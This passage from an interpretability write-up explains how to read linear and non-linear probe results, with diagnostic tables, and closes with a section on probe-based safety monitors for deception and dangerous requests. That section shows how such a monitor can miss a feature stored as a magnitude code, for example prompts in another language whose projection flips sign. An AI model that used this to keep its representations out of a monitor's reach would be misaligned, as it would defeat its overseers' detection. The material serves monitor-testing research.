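A researcher can check whether a layer encodes a feature linearly by training a quadratic or small multilayer probe on the same activations as the linear probe. In the first layer of Mamba, a multilayer probe predicted bracket depth about 6 percentage points more accurately than a linear one. By the next layer, both were more than 99.9% accurate. The first layer seems to have stored part of the information in a non-linear form that the second layer converted to a linear one.

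The label is harder to check, because the researcher has to think of a better one. Lee and colleagues note that whether a feature appears linear can depend on exactly how it is defined, as happened with the labels for Othello pieces. A quadratic probe would have succeeded even with the wrong labels, so its success alone doesn't show whether the label was unsuitable or the feature is stored in the magnitude of activations.

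In simple cases, each explanation predicts a different pattern of results after a linear probe has failed:

| Explanation | Linear probe, more examples | Quadratic probe, same activations | Linear probe, other layers and tokens | Linear probe, redefined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | Chance | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Magnitude code | Chance | Succeeds | May succeed | Chance |
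| Wrong layer or token | Chance | Chance | Succeeds | Chance |
| Wrong label | Chance | Often succeeds | Chance | Succeeds |
| Too little data | Succeeds | Chance | Chance | Chance |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, and that column shows which check separates them. But more than one explanation can apply at once. For example, a quadratic probe has more weights to learn than a linear one, so it may fail on a magnitude code until the researcher also collects more data.

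A feature's absence is the hardest conclusion to establish, because the same results would follow if the researcher had not yet tried the right layer, label or type of probe. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves more generally that a probe can establish that a network distinguishes two cases, but cannot establish that the network fails to distinguish them if the probe itself merges them. A model's behaviour can sometimes rule out absence. For example, BlueDot's classifier could not have reported countries so accurately if an earlier layer had lost that information.

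### What each combination of results supports

An intervention helps most when it changes the quantity the probe reads, such as the projection for a linear code or the radius for a magnitude code. In the table, an intervention is successful if it changes the output as predicted and a random edit of the same size does not.

| Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Intervention | What the results support |
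|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | No better | Succeeds | The layer has a linear code for the feature, and the model uses it |
| Succeeds | No better | No effect | The feature is readable, but the model may ignore it, use another copy or restore it later |
| Chance | Succeeds | Succeeds | The model uses a non-linear code, which is a magnitude code if changing only the magnitude is enough |
| Chance | Succeeds | No effect | The information is present, but the probe may have computed the feature itself |
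| Chance | Chance | Succeeds | The model uses a code that neither probe can read |
| Chance | Chance | No effect | The tests found nothing, and the feature may or may not be present |

The smallest GRUs came close to the fifth combination, which may look contradictory. Linear and multilayer probes failed on them, but edits based on the onion hypothesis usually worked. In the third combination, the two probes can fail on different inputs, so comparing only their average scores may understate how much the model relies on a non-linear code.

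All six inferences apply only to inputs like those in the test. A linear probe that recovers a radius on one dataset can fail to recover it on a more varied one, so the same model could move from the first row to the third without any change to its weights.

### Silence from a safety monitor

Developers can use a linear probe as a safety monitor that reads a model's activations as the model runs and raises an alarm when the probe's score crosses a threshold. If they train such a probe to detect deception and it never beats chance, the failure establishes only what is in the first column of the table. The model may still represent deception in a form that the probe cannot read.

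A monitor that passes its tests can also fail later. Suppose a model stores "this request is dangerous" in the absolute value of a projection, with 3 for dangerous requests and 1 for harmless ones. If all the training prompts have positive projections, a linear monitor with a threshold at 2 classifies them perfectly. If prompts in another language have negative projections, a dangerous one gives −3, which is below the threshold, so the monitor misses it. A quadratic monitor would catch it only if it had learned to square the projection, and it may not learn this from the positive prompts because a linear rule already fits them perfectly.

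Developers can learn what to conclude when a monitor detects nothing by testing it on signals they add themselves. They could take activations from ordinary prompts, shift some along a direction and change the radius of others within a plane, then count how many of each the monitor detects. If a linear monitor detects nearly all the shifts but none of the changes in radius, a negative result from it is evidence that the model has no linear signal of that size, but doesn't show whether the model has the feature in another form.
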